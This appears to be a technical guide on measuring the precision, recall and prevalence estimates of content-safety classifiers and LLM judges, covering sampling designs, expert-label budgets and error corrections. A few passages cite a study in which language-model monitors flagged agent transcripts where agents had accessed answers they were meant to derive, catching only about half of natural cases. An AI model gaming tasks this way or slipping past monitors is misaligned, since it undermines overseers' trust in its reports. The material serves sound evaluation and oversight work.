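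Red-team items are posts or prompts that people write to get past the classifier. They are good for discovering weaknesses, but they don't measure recall for ordinary users, because the share that gets through depends on the attackers' skill and persistence and on how the operator counts attempts. For example, if an attacker fails 20 times and succeeds on the 21st, recall is 95% per attempt and 0% per attacker.

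User reports come from live traffic but cover it unevenly. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, people under-report many harms, and some don't report content they were looking for. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon has no reason to complain when it answers. If users reported 20 of the 100 misses in the running example, an operator who treated those as the only misses would calculate a recall of 900/920, or 97.8%. Twenty confirmed misses still prove that recall is no higher than 97.8%, so reports give an upper bound, whereas a clean random sample gives a lower bound.

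With a second detector, the operator can use capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. If the classifier catches *a* harmful items, the second detector catches *b*, and *m* items are in both sets, the estimated total number of harmful items is *ab/m* and the classifier's estimated recall is *m/b*. These estimates are reliable only if the two detectors' catches are independent. In practice, both tend to catch the obvious cases and miss the same subtle ones, so the estimated recall is too high.

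Capture–recapture can greatly overestimate recall, as it would have with Mohl and colleagues' data. Their human reviewers confirmed 62 transcripts in which an agent had access to the answer it was supposed to work out. One language model had flagged 52 of these and another had flagged 32, with 31 flagged by both. From these flags alone, capture–recapture would put the total at about 54 and the first model's recall at 97%. That model's recall on the 62 confirmed transcripts was 84%, and only 70% after a correction for reviewers deliberately checking more flagged transcripts than unflagged ones. Even 70% may be too high, because the reviewers could see what the models had flagged.

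Operators can also plant known harmful content in the traffic and count how much of it the classifier flags. This gives them as many harmful items as they want and tests the whole system, including any bugs between the upload and the verdict. But some detector or person already caught the items that come from past removals, and synthetic items may be too obvious. When Mohl and colleagues instructed agents to reveal that they had seen the answer, two language models almost always flagged the transcript. The same models caught only 53% and 47% of violations that arose naturally during development.

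Any of these sets can show whether a new version of the classifier catches more or fewer of the items in that set. An operator who reports recall on one of them should name the set, because none of them gives the miss rate on live traffic.

### Separate figures for languages, harms and groups

Measuring precision to within 5 points in each of the EU's 24 official languages takes 24 × 138, or 3,312 labels. Splitting each language into ten categories of harm raises this to 33,120. Measuring recall in the 24 languages by uniform sampling, at a prevalence of 0.1% in each, would take 3.3 million labels, which is more than three days of all the traffic in the running example.

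These totals assume that the operator can sample each group separately. If it instead draws one sample from all flagged items, it needs a sample of 13,800 to get 138 items in a language that accounts for 1% of the total. Demographic groups are often even harder to sample, because the operator may not know which group a post is about until an expert has read it.

Breaking down an existing test set by category requires no new labels, but the figures for each category are less certain. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tested an LLM judge on about 1,700 examples. In the two smallest categories, with 159 and 183 examples, the margin of error on its accuracy was typically 6 to 8 points.

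Comparing groups takes more labels than measuring each one. If precision is 90% in one language and 85% in another, an operator needs about 680 labels in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. With 24 separate 95% intervals, there is a 71% chance that at least one excludes the true value. Reducing this chance to 5% while keeping the half-width at 5 points takes about 340 labels per language instead of 138.

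Pinterest reduces the number of labels it needs by drawing one sample a day and calculating every breakdown from it, so each label counts towards the figures for a country, a part of the site and an age of content. It still uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day in each of three example policy areas, and more for rarer harms and finer breakdowns. It can collect this many only because a language model supplies most of them.

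### Sample sizes in published evaluations

Researchers who validate LLM judges often give no reason for the sample sizes they choose, as Kim (2026) notes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. In an informal search of psychology articles that used language models and reported metrics such as precision and recall, Anglin found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives one of the few explicit recommendations, at least 30 human labels per condition for correcting an LLM judge's verdicts. That is far too few to study rare harm, since 30 random items from the running example would have only a 3% chance of including any harmful items. Even for a common outcome, an accuracy of 90% estimated from 30 labels has a margin of error of about 11 points.

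Mohl and colleagues planned to collect 100 confirmed violations, which they calculated was enough to measure a recall of 85% to within 8.5 points (the formula above gives 7). At a prevalence of 10%, they would have had to read about 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find that many. They therefore concentrated on transcripts that the language models had flagged, but 742 reviews yielded only 10 to 62 confirmed violations of each type. For the type with 10, the interval for the better model's recall ran from 42% to 100%.

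Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark appears to need far fewer labels. Hu repeatedly drew random subsets of its items and ranked five models by F1 on each. With 100 items per benchmark (700 in all), the ranking was the same in all 200 draws. With 50 per benchmark, it was the same in 92% of draws. Rankings by calibration error were less stable.

But ranking these models was easy, because their F1 scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 and no two were closer than 0.03. Each subset of 100 was also half of the full set Hu compared it with, which makes the rankings look more stable than they would be on fresh items.

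A stable ranking on balanced items may also be the wrong ranking for live traffic. On Safety-Flag, Gemma-2-9B ranks first, with a false-positive rate of 27% and a miss rate of 7.5%, while OLMo-2-7B ranks fourth, with rates of 10% and 54%. If those rates held in the running example, Gemma would catch 925 harmful items a day and wrongly flag about 272,000 harmless ones, while OLMo would catch 459 and wrongly flag about 98,000. OLMo would have higher precision and F1, despite missing more than half of the harmful items. Hu reaches a similar result by adding up the losses from both kinds of error. OLMo has the lowest total loss when harmful content makes up 5% of traffic or less.

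Balanced sets are also too small to measure the low false-positive rates needed on live traffic. Safety-Flag has about 700 harmless items. If a classifier flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.43% by the rule of three, or about 4,300 false flags a day in the running example. The 700 or so harmful items in Safety-Flag are enough to measure a recall of 90% to within about 2 points, but only for the mix of harms in the seven benchmarks.

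## Choosing which items experts label

When experts label a uniform sample of passed items, nearly everything they see is plainly harmless. The team can instead use a score to sample likely misses more often, and the estimate stays unbiased as long as the team knows each item's chance of selection and corrects for it. This typically saves fewer labels than expected, because some misses have low scores.

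### Dividing passed items by score

Stratified sampling divides items into groups called strata, takes a random sample from each, and weights the results by the size of the groups. If stratum h holds N_h of the N items, and a share p̂_h of the items labelled there are harmful, the estimated harmful share of the whole is

p̂ = Σ (N_h / N) p̂_h.

In the running example, suppose a second model scores the 989,110 passed items, and the 1% with the highest scores include 60 of the 100 misses.

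| | Top 1% by score | Remaining 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 9,891 | 979,219 |
| Misses | 60 | 40 |
| Labels needed to find one miss | 165 | about 24,500 |
| Best share of the labels | 11% | 89% |

The last row comes from Neyman allocation, the division of labels that gives the most precise estimate. With n labels in all, stratum h should get

n_h = n × N_h σ_h / Σ N_k σ_k,

where σ_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)) is the standard deviation of the labels in that stratum. When harm is rare, N_h σ_h is close to the square root of the number of items times the number of misses. That is about 770 for the top 1% and 6,260 for the rest.

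The best division sends nine labels in ten to the remainder, where experts find almost nothing, because the remainder is so large that uncertainty about its few misses dominates the total. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026), a forecasting paper, shows that any other division multiplies the variance by Σ (a*_h)² / a_h, where a_h is the share of labels a stratum gets and a*_h is its best share. Splitting the labels equally would raise the variance by 61%. Putting 90% of them in the top 1% would raise it almost eightfold, making the estimate far less precise than one from a uniform sample.

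The best division of labels gives half the variance of a uniform sample. Measuring recall to within about 5 points would therefore take about 61,000 labels instead of 123,000, which is still a lot of expert time.

With a more realistic 10,000 labels, experts would label about 8,900 items from the remainder, and there is a 70% chance that none of those items would be misses. In that case, the remainder could hold up to 330 misses by the rule of three. Recall could then be as low as 70%, even if the team knew about all 60 misses in the top 1%. Experts could instead label every item in the top 1% for about the same effort, but they would learn nothing about the other 40 misses, and an operator who forgot about those would report a recall of 94%.

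### Finding a good division without knowing the answer

Neyman allocation depends on the number of misses in each stratum, which the team is trying to find out. Wei and colleagues therefore start with a pilot, in which they label a few items in each stratum, estimate the standard deviations, and divide the remaining labels accordingly. They also add one imaginary harmful label and one imaginary harmless label to each stratum's pilot, so that no stratum looks free of harm just because the pilot was small.

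In their simulation on news comments, the best settings needed about half as many labels as random sampling. They then looked for personal attacks that moderators had left up in six Reddit forums, using eight strata and 50 pilot labels in each. From the pilot labels, they calculated that stratification would reduce the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, even though they had trained the scoring model on a different forum.

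But personal attacks made up 1.5% to 7% of those comments. In the running example, 50 pilot labels in the top 1% would include no misses 74% of the time. If neither pilot found a miss, the imaginary labels would make the two strata look equally risky, and the formula would divide the labels between them in proportion to their size, as a uniform sample would. For rare harms, a team is better off pooling labels from earlier audits to estimate each stratum's risk.

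Meta also uses stratified sampling to measure prevalence for some types of violation, sampling more heavily where the context makes a violation likelier.

### Giving every item its own chance

Weighted sampling makes better use of a detailed score than stratified sampling because it gives each item its own chance of selection, rather than the same chance for every item in a group. The example below uses the same two groups to keep the numbers simple.

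1. Assign each item a weight. Here, items in the top 1% get a weight of 12 and all others get 1.
2. Divide each weight by the total, 1,097,911, to get the item's draw probability p. This is about 1 in 91,500 for a top item and 1 in 1.1 million for any other.
3. Draw m items with these probabilities, and have experts label them.
4. Count each miss found as 1/(mp) misses. With 10,000 draws, a miss from the top 1% counts as about 9 and a miss from the rest counts as about 110.

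On average, experts find 6.6 misses in the top 1%, which count as 60, and 0.36 in the rest, which count as 40, giving the correct total of 100. Someone who skipped the last step would see about 6.9 misses in 10,000 labels, estimate 685 among all passed items, and put recall at 57% instead of 90%.

Dividing each item's result by its draw probability removes the bias, whatever the weights are. An item with draw probability p contributes y/p when it is drawn, where y is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, so its average contribution per draw is p × y/p = y. The only condition is that p can't be zero. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that the estimate leaves out the errors in any items that can't be drawn.

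To measure prevalence as a share of views, the same idea leads to the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator. If item i has C_i views, and Y_i is 1 when it is harmful and 0 when it isn't, the estimate is

θ̂ = Σ (C_i Y_i / p_i) / Σ (C_i / p_i),

summed over the draws. The top estimates harmful views and the bottom estimates all views, each multiplied by m, which cancels. A ratio of two estimates has a small bias of its own, but this shrinks as the sample grows.

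Uneven weights can make an estimate depend on a handful of items. The usual check is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ a_i)² / Σ a_i², where a_i = C_i / p_i.

If all the a_i are equal, ESS equals the number of draws. In the example, with one view per item, ESS is about 9,100 for 10,000 draws. Yet the estimate is as precise as one from 20,000 uniform labels, because ESS measures only how uneven the weights are, not how many misses the sample contains. A team should track both ESS and the number of misses found.

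### Why more harmful items can mean no more precision

Sampling items in proportion to their chance of being a miss would find more misses, but the estimate of total misses would be no more precise than one from a uniform sample. An item in the top 1% is about 148 times as likely to be a miss as any other passed item. If it were also 148 times as likely to be drawn, experts would find about 37 misses in 10,000 labels, compared with seven under the weights above and one in a uniform sample. Nearly all 37 would come from the top 1%, however, and a single miss from the rest would add 244 to the estimated total.

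The best weight is the square root of the risk, and the square root of 148 is about 12. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) describes a general rule for choosing test items that reduces to this square root when each verdict is either right or wrong. The number of harmful items in a sample is therefore a poor measure of how well a sampling scheme works, although it's the easiest one to report.

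### Pinterest's daily sample

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* describes the most detailed published example of weighted sampling in content moderation. Each day, Pinterest gives every item that anyone viewed a weight of

w = C^ν (s^γ + ε),

where C is the number of views and s is a risk score from its safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and risk matter, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps low-scoring items in play. Items without a score, such as very new ones, get a typical value like the day's median.

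To sample from tens of millions of items in one pass, the system generates a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, calculates −log(U)/w, where w is the item's weight, and keeps the m items with the smallest results. Items with large weights tend to get small results, so the system is more likely to keep them.

Over a year of daily runs at Pinterest, adding the risk score raised the harmful share of the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with weighting by views alone. The number of labels needed doesn't fall by the same factors, as the previous example shows. Pinterest's simulations, which use 300,000 artificial items, 0.5% of them harmful, and samples of 10,000, give a better idea of the saving. Adding the score raised the harmful share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Getting an interval that narrow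 without the score would have taken about 3.4 times as many labels.

Relying more heavily on the score helped only up to a point. Raising γ from 1 to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15% but cut the effective sample size to 8% of the draws. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were harmful, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 and wider than without the score. A few items with very large values of 1/p dominated every estimate.

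Pinterest also tested what happens when the score gets worse at separating harmful items from harmless ones. In the most severe case, the interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. The harmful share of the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, which was a clearer sign of the problem than the effective sample size, which hardly changed. When Pinterest updates its scoring model, it samples with both the old and new scores and checks that the two estimates agree.

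| Policy area | Labels a day | Detectable change from one week to the next |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

These changes are relative, so a rise of 6% would take prevalence from 0.100% to 0.106%. The test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of the stated size. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, but its formulas imply that detecting a 5% change requires at least 900 harmful items in the daily sample, or 9% of the sample in area C. A team that measures a much rarer harm with 10,000 labels a day would probably miss changes of this size.

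An LLM labels almost all of these items, and people check a random subsample each day. The detectable changes account only for sampling error, and more labels would not remove any mistakes the LLM makes consistently.

### Choosing items to train on

For retraining, a team wants labels on the items that will improve the classifier most, whether or not they resemble ordinary traffic. Active learning methods use the current model to pick these items, usually in batches, and retrain it after each batch.

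Uncertainty sampling picks the items the classifier is least certain about, such as those with scores near the threshold. Labeling these items tends to sharpen the boundary between harmful and harmless, but a batch may contain fifty near-copies of the same post. Diversity sampling avoids this by choosing items that differ from one another, typically by comparing a model's numerical representations of them. It also works for a new policy, when the classifier's scores mean little. Disagreement sampling runs several models and picks items they classify differently. This can reveal harmful items that one model confidently scored as harmless, if another model flagged them.

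Most evidence on how many labels these methods save comes from outside safety. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026) reviewed 164 studies on identifying animals in recordings and photographs, where the items of interest are also rare and experts are also scarce. Seven of the studies reported that active learning needed fewer labels than random selection, by an average of 64%. But one study found that uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection over much of its test, and another found that diversity sampling alone saved no labels. Methods that combined the two did best.

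Those savings may also be smaller when real experts do the labeling. Most of the studies used labels that already existed, so every label counted as the same amount of work. In practice, the most informative items are often ambiguous and take longer to judge. The benefits also may not last at companies that often replace their classifiers. McEwen and colleagues cite evidence that labels chosen for one model don't reliably help a model with a different design.

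### Why training labels can't measure error

If experts label the 1,000 items closest to the threshold and find that the classifier got 400 of them wrong, its error rate on those items is 40%, but on all traffic in the running example it is 1%. The sample also excludes misses with very low scores, however many there are. A threshold or score correction fitted to these labels would be unreliable because the sample doesn't represent all traffic.

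It would be convenient to reweight the labels afterwards, as in weighted sampling. But a list of the 1,000 most uncertain items has no draw probabilities to divide by, since every other item had no chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random from all remaining items with some small probability ε, and otherwise taking the item that the active-learning method prefers. Every item then has a known chance. If N is the number of items, M the number of labels, and q the probability of the item chosen at step m, each result gets the weight

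v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) q) − 1).

When the labels are a tiny fraction of the traffic, this is close to 1/(Nq), the same correction as before. The formula also accounts for the system never picking an item twice and for later choices depending on earlier labels.

The result is unbiased but can be very imprecise. With ε at 1%, only about ten of 1,000 labels would come from random draws, and those ten would have to represent almost all traffic. Reserving separate labels for measurement is more dependable, and McEwen and colleagues also recommend it.

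Farquhar and colleagues also found that these weights help little when training neural networks and sometimes make them worse. The bias towards informative items seems to help such models generalise. A team should therefore correct for how items were selected when evaluating a classifier, but probably not when training one.

### Google's few hundred expert labels

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, tested active learning on a real safety task, detecting ads that break Google's policies. A language model first labels a large set of ads using only a written description of the violation. The system then clusters the ads labelled harmful separately from those labelled harmless. Where the two kinds of cluster overlap, it picks pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels and sends them to experts. This selects for both uncertainty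 and diversity. The system trains the model on about half of the expert labels, chosen at random, and tests it on the rest, repeating the cycle until the model stops improving.

The researchers compared this process with training on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. They used two small models and two tasks, and measured agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa.

| Task and model size | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on expert labels | Agreement between experts |
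|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, 1.8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Easier, 3.25 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder, 1.8 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder, 3.25 billion parameters | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved substantially, while the smaller one only matched its earlier performance, though with far less data. Neither came close to the level of agreement among the experts.

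The headline 10,000-fold reduction is for larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results. In the experiments, training took about 400 expert labels for the easier task and 250 for the harder one, a 250- to 400-fold reduction. Testing took another 250 and 150 labels, respectively. Two experts rated each item, so the total was about 1,300 judgments for the easier task and 800 for the harder one, which is still very few.

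It is less clear that the selection method caused the improvement. The crowd labels matched the experts' verdicts poorly, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.41, and only about 5% of them were positive, compared with 40% of the expert labels. The study included no model trained on randomly chosen items labelled by experts, which would have separated the effect of selection from the effect of better labels. Google's *Agile Classifiers*, a tutorial on building custom safety classifiers, reports an F1 score of 0.80 after training on 200 examples from a public dataset, with no active learning. The task is different, but the result suggests that a few hundred good labels can be enough to train a fairly accurate classifier, however a team picks them.

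Krause and Chang say that expert labels need a kappa above 0.8 to outperform crowd labels reliably. Performance on their harder task still improved with a kappa just below that, so 0.8 is better treated as a rule of thumb than a strict cut-off. They also tested the models on the confusing ads that the process had selected, so the results show which training method handles such ads better, but not how many violations either would miss among ordinary ads.

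### Dividing the budget

A reasonable starting point is to use a few hundred labels on a random sample of flagged items to measure precision, and to divide the rest as follows.

| Part | Share | How to choose the items | Use of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | Uniformly from passed items | Measurement first, training later |
| Score-weighted | 40% | From passed items, weighted by the square root of estimated risk | Measurement first, training later |
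| Training | 20% | By uncertainty, diversity and disagreement | Training only |

The team treats the first two parts as one sample. Each item's draw probability is the average of its probabilities under the two methods, and the team divides the item's contribution to the estimate by that average. With 10,000 labels in total, the 8,000 for measurement would be about as informative in the running example as 15,300 labels on items drawn uniformly at random.

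The random part limits the harm from a bad score. A variance bound from Ashouritaklimi and colleagues implies that if half the draws are uniform, the variance can be at most about twice that of a fully uniform sample. Even with a useless score, the 8,000 labels would give about the same precision as 4,000 drawn uniformly. This protection is worth having, since a standard method of actively choosing test items did worse than random sampling on two image-recognition datasets, probably because the model guiding it predicted errors poorly.

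The 20% share for training is a judgment, because no trial on a safety classifier has established the best share. Google's results suggest that a few hundred labels per policy may be enough, so 2,000 could cover three to five policies. If the team doesn't plan to retrain, those labels should go to measurement instead. Once the team has published its estimates, it can add the labels from the first two parts to the training data, but it then needs new labels to test the retrained classifier.

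## Using an AI judge for most labels and experts to correct it

Pinterest's LLM judge labels over a million items a day, about a hundred times as many as human reviewers could, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. To keep the judge's mistakes from biasing the prevalence estimate, a team can use a two-tier design, in which the judge labels a large probability sample and experts label a small random subset of it. The team then estimates the judge's error rates from the items with both labels and uses them to correct the judge's total.

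Using an AI judge for most labels and experts to correct it saves a lot of expert time when harm is common, but when harm is rare it saves little unless the team also changes which items the experts label.

### Correcting the judge's count

The judge's raw figure is the share of items it marks as harmful. Some of those items are harmful and some are not. With π for prevalence, r for the judge's recall and f for its false-positive rate, the raw share q is

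q = rπ + f(1 − π).

The first term is the harm the judge recognises, and the second is the harmless content it marks by mistake. Rearranging gives q = f + (r − f)π, so

π = (q − f) / (r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It subtracts the false positives and then scales the result up to allow for missed harm. It works only if r is larger than f, meaning the judge does better than chance.

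Suppose a judge with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% labels the million items in the running example, of which 1,000 are harmful. It flags 900 harmful items and 999 harmless ones, 1,899 in all. The raw prevalence estimate is therefore 0.19%, which is 90% too high. The correction gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%.

False positives matter most here because harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. The relative error of the raw figure is

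f/π − (1 − r + f).

Missed harm can lower the raw figure by at most 100%, but false positives raise it by about f/π, which grows without limit as harm gets rarer. The raw figure would be 0.15% if this judge's recall fell from 90% to 50%, and 0.29% if its false-positive rate doubled to 0.2%. The judge overstates any prevalence below about 1%, even though 99.9% of its verdicts are correct.

### How certain the corrected figure is

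A team knows r and f only from the items its experts have labelled, so the corrected figure is uncertain even if the judge has labelled every item. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an interval that counts both kinds of uncertainty. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²,

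where n is the number of items that only the judge labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful items that experts labelled. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each class before calculating r and f, and make similar small adjustments to q and to the centre of the interval. More judge labels shrink only the first term. The other two depend on the experts.

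Lee and colleagues tested the interval on a simulated judge with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate, using 1,000 judge labels and 200 expert labels. Over 10,000 runs, the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. An interval around the judge's raw figure almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate.

They also give a rule for dividing expert labels between the two classes:

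m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/q − 1) √(f / (1 − r)).

In the running example, the ratio is about 53 harmless items to 1 harmful item, so 10,000 labels would cover about 9,810 harmless items and 190 harmful ones. The margin of error would be 0.070 percentage points, compared with 0.097 for an equal split. Most of the labels go to harmless items because most of the uncertainty is about f, which can be estimated only from them. Those items should come from ordinary traffic, not from a gold set full of difficult cases. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten labels per class, which is too few here because a sample of ten harmless items would include a mistake by this judge only 1% of the time.

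However, if the experts labelled 10,000 random items and the team ignored the judge, the margin would be 0.062 points, so using the judge has made the estimate worse. Lee and colleagues found the same thing for a common outcome. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. Even in the most favourable case, with half the items in each class, a judge that is equally accurate on both classes has to get more than 85% right for the correction to help. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

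### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference uses the same two sets of labels without estimating r and f. It takes the judge's average over the large sample and subtracts its average error on the expert-labelled items. If experts find 10 harmful items in a random 10,000 and the judge marks 19, the judge's average error is 0.09 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's raw average of 0.19% over the large sample leaves 0.10%.

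A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge only as much influence as it deserves:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the large sample − judge's average on the labelled items).

The team chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. If the judge is useless, the best λ is 0, and the estimate is just the average of the experts' labels. For the judge in the running example, the best λ is 0.47.

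*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for large samples, the tuned version is the most precise of the three and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise. Its formulas give these margins for the running example, with 10,000 random expert labels and unlimited judge labels.

| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points | Random expert labels needed for the same margin without a judge |
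|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 0.062 | 10,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.072 | 7,400 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.065 | 9,100 |
| Tuned version | 0.047 | 17,400 |

Only the tuned version does better than ignoring the judge.

Chen and colleagues found a similar ranking of methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena. They had 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair of models and used human labels for a tenth of them. The tuned version's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen's. For some pairs, the interval around the judge's raw figure never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits of the data.

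Rogan–Gladen's advantage is that it stays correct when prevalence changes. Suppose prevalence doubles to 0.2% and the team combines new judge labels with last month's expert labels. Rogan–Gladen gives 0.20%, ordinary prediction-powered inference gives 0.19%, and the tuned version gives 0.14% because it relies heavily on the experts' old average. The tuned version is therefore better when the expert labels are fresh, but Rogan–Gladen is better between audits if the judge's error rates haven't changed.

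### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

With unlimited judge labels, the tuned version reduces the number of expert labels needed by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. For yes-or-no verdicts,

ρ² = π(1 − π)(r − f)² / (q(1 − q)).

When harm is rare and f is small, this is close to r × (rπ/q), which is the judge's recall times its precision. A judge with 50% precision and 90% recall has a ρ² of about 0.45, which reduces the number of expert labels needed by a factor of 1.8. A tenfold reduction would require a ρ² of 0.9, for example from about 95% precision and 95% recall. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a judge that accurate would wrongly flag only one in 20,000 harmless items.

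Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better with the same yes-or-no verdicts if the items that experts label are a random sample. They also prove that the judge can't reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half when its agreement with the experts is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the model it evaluates.

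For prevalence, the equivalent of the model's score is the share of items that are harmless, so the limit of two applies whenever the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are harmful items. For rare harms, this follows because the harmful items the judge misses count towards both totals. The remaining mistakes are false positives, and the remaining harmful items are those the judge recognises, so there must be at least as many false positives as recognised items. Precision is then at most 50%, and so is ρ².

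The judge in the running example makes 1,099 mistakes for 1,000 harmful items, so the limit applies, and the actual saving is 1.7. If the judge made half as many mistakes as there are harmful items, the limit would be four.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with 2024 models, using an AI judge saved less than half the labels on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, except when the best models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped slightly. Newer judges make fewer mistakes, but a judge that is wrong on one item in a thousand still can't save more than half the labels for a harm that appears in one item in a thousand.

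High agreement between the AI judge and the experts doesn't guarantee that fewer expert labels will be needed. If the experts mark 0.1% of items as harmful, a judge that marks nothing as harmful will still agree with them on 99.9% of items.

### Letting the judge choose what experts read

These limits assume that experts label random items. Dorner and colleagues suggest that stratified sampling might avoid these limits, and for rare harms the judge's verdict is a very good way to form the strata.

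In the running example, one stratum holds the 1,899 items that the judge marked as harmful, of which 900 are harmful. The other holds the 998,101 unmarked items, of which 100 are harmful. Neyman allocation, described in the previous section, would give about 870 of 10,000 expert labels to the first stratum and 9,130 to the second. The margin of error falls to about 0.021 percentage points. Without a judge, reaching that margin would take more than 80,000 expert labels on randomly chosen items. Most of the gain comes from checking the marked items directly, because experts can then count the judge's false positives instead of searching for them among a million harmless items.

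This design is weakest in the second stratum. There is a 40% chance that the 9,130 labels there would include no harmful items the judge missed. In that case, by the rule of three, the judge could still have missed up to about 330 harmful items per million. A team should report this upper limit alongside the margin of error. Even so, this design uses the judge far better than any formula applied to random labels.

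### How Pinterest governs its judge

Before Pinterest launches a prevalence metric, policy experts review the judge's prompt, and engineers tune it to minimize false positives without letting recall fall too low. They then test the judge on a gold set and compare its prevalence estimates with those from a majority vote of three human reviewers. Pinterest launches the metric only if the differences are within limits set for that policy.

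After launch, Pinterest selects items for its daily human checks using the same weights as the sample itself, because a judge's error rate may be higher on risky or widely viewed content. Suppose 5% of harmless items receive half of all views, and the judge wrongly marks 1% of those items and 0.05% of the rest as harmful. Its false-positive rate is about 0.1% per item but 0.5% per view. A team that used the per-item rate to correct a figure based on views would leave most of the false positives in.

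Pinterest normally publishes the raw figure. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when f reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the gap between judge and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric should detect. This avoids adding the correction's uncertainty when the bias is small.

The one-tenth threshold is a rule of thumb. Because f/q is almost exactly the share of marked items that are harmless, the rule means applying the correction when the judge's precision falls below about 90%. Experts can measure precision to within 5 percentage points by checking 138 marked items. Measuring f directly would take far more labels. At a measured prevalence of 0.1%, experts would have to label 30,000 harmless items, and find no mistakes by the judge, to show that f is below 0.01%.

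The paper on the daily system reports that turnaround time fell by a factor of about 15, operating cost by a factor of more than 10, and the cost per thousand labels by about 95%, a factor of 20. Tian and colleagues report that switching from majority votes of three people cut cost by a factor of more than 30 and turnaround time by a factor of 10. Neither paper states how many expert labels Pinterest still needs to check and correct the judge.

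Recall depends heavily on which model is the judge. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 percentage points above that of a single trained reviewer, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points below, a spread of 18 points. In another area the spread was about 16 points. Part of the difference reflects a trade-off, since Claude also had fewer false positives than Gemini in the first area. Still, if a judge's recall fell from 90% to 72%, it would find a fifth less harm in unchanged traffic, a drop several times larger than the weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% that Pinterest can detect with its metrics.

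### When the judge's error rates change

Model providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so Pinterest uses fixed model versions where it can and records which model and prompt produced each label. It also reruns the judge on an unchanged gold set, but this is a poor way to detect small changes in f. If the set held 1,000 harmless items with the same mix as live traffic, a rise in f from 0.1% to 0.2% would mean one extra mistake.

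A more sensitive test is to run the old and new versions on the same large sample and have experts read only the items on which they disagree. If f doubled in the running example, the new version would mark about 1,000 more harmless items per million. Experts who read 100 of the newly marked items would find almost nothing harmful, so they would know that the rise came from harmless items being marked.

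The main danger of reusing old expert labels is that new content can change the error rates even when the model stays the same. If f rose to 0.2% and the team kept correcting with the old 0.1%, the corrected prevalence would appear to double to 0.21% even though the true prevalence hadn't changed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shift in the error rates does more damage when the judge is weak, because the Rogan–Gladen formula divides the shift by r − f, known as Youden's J. In the paper's case study, Mistral Large judged biology answers from two small language models. J was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models favoured the wrong one with high confidence.

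Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference before trusting a shared correction. That is sensible for common outcomes, but J is too coarse for rare harms. In the example above, J falls only from 0.899 to 0.898 when f doubles. Operators measuring a rare harm should track f itself or the judge's precision on marked items.

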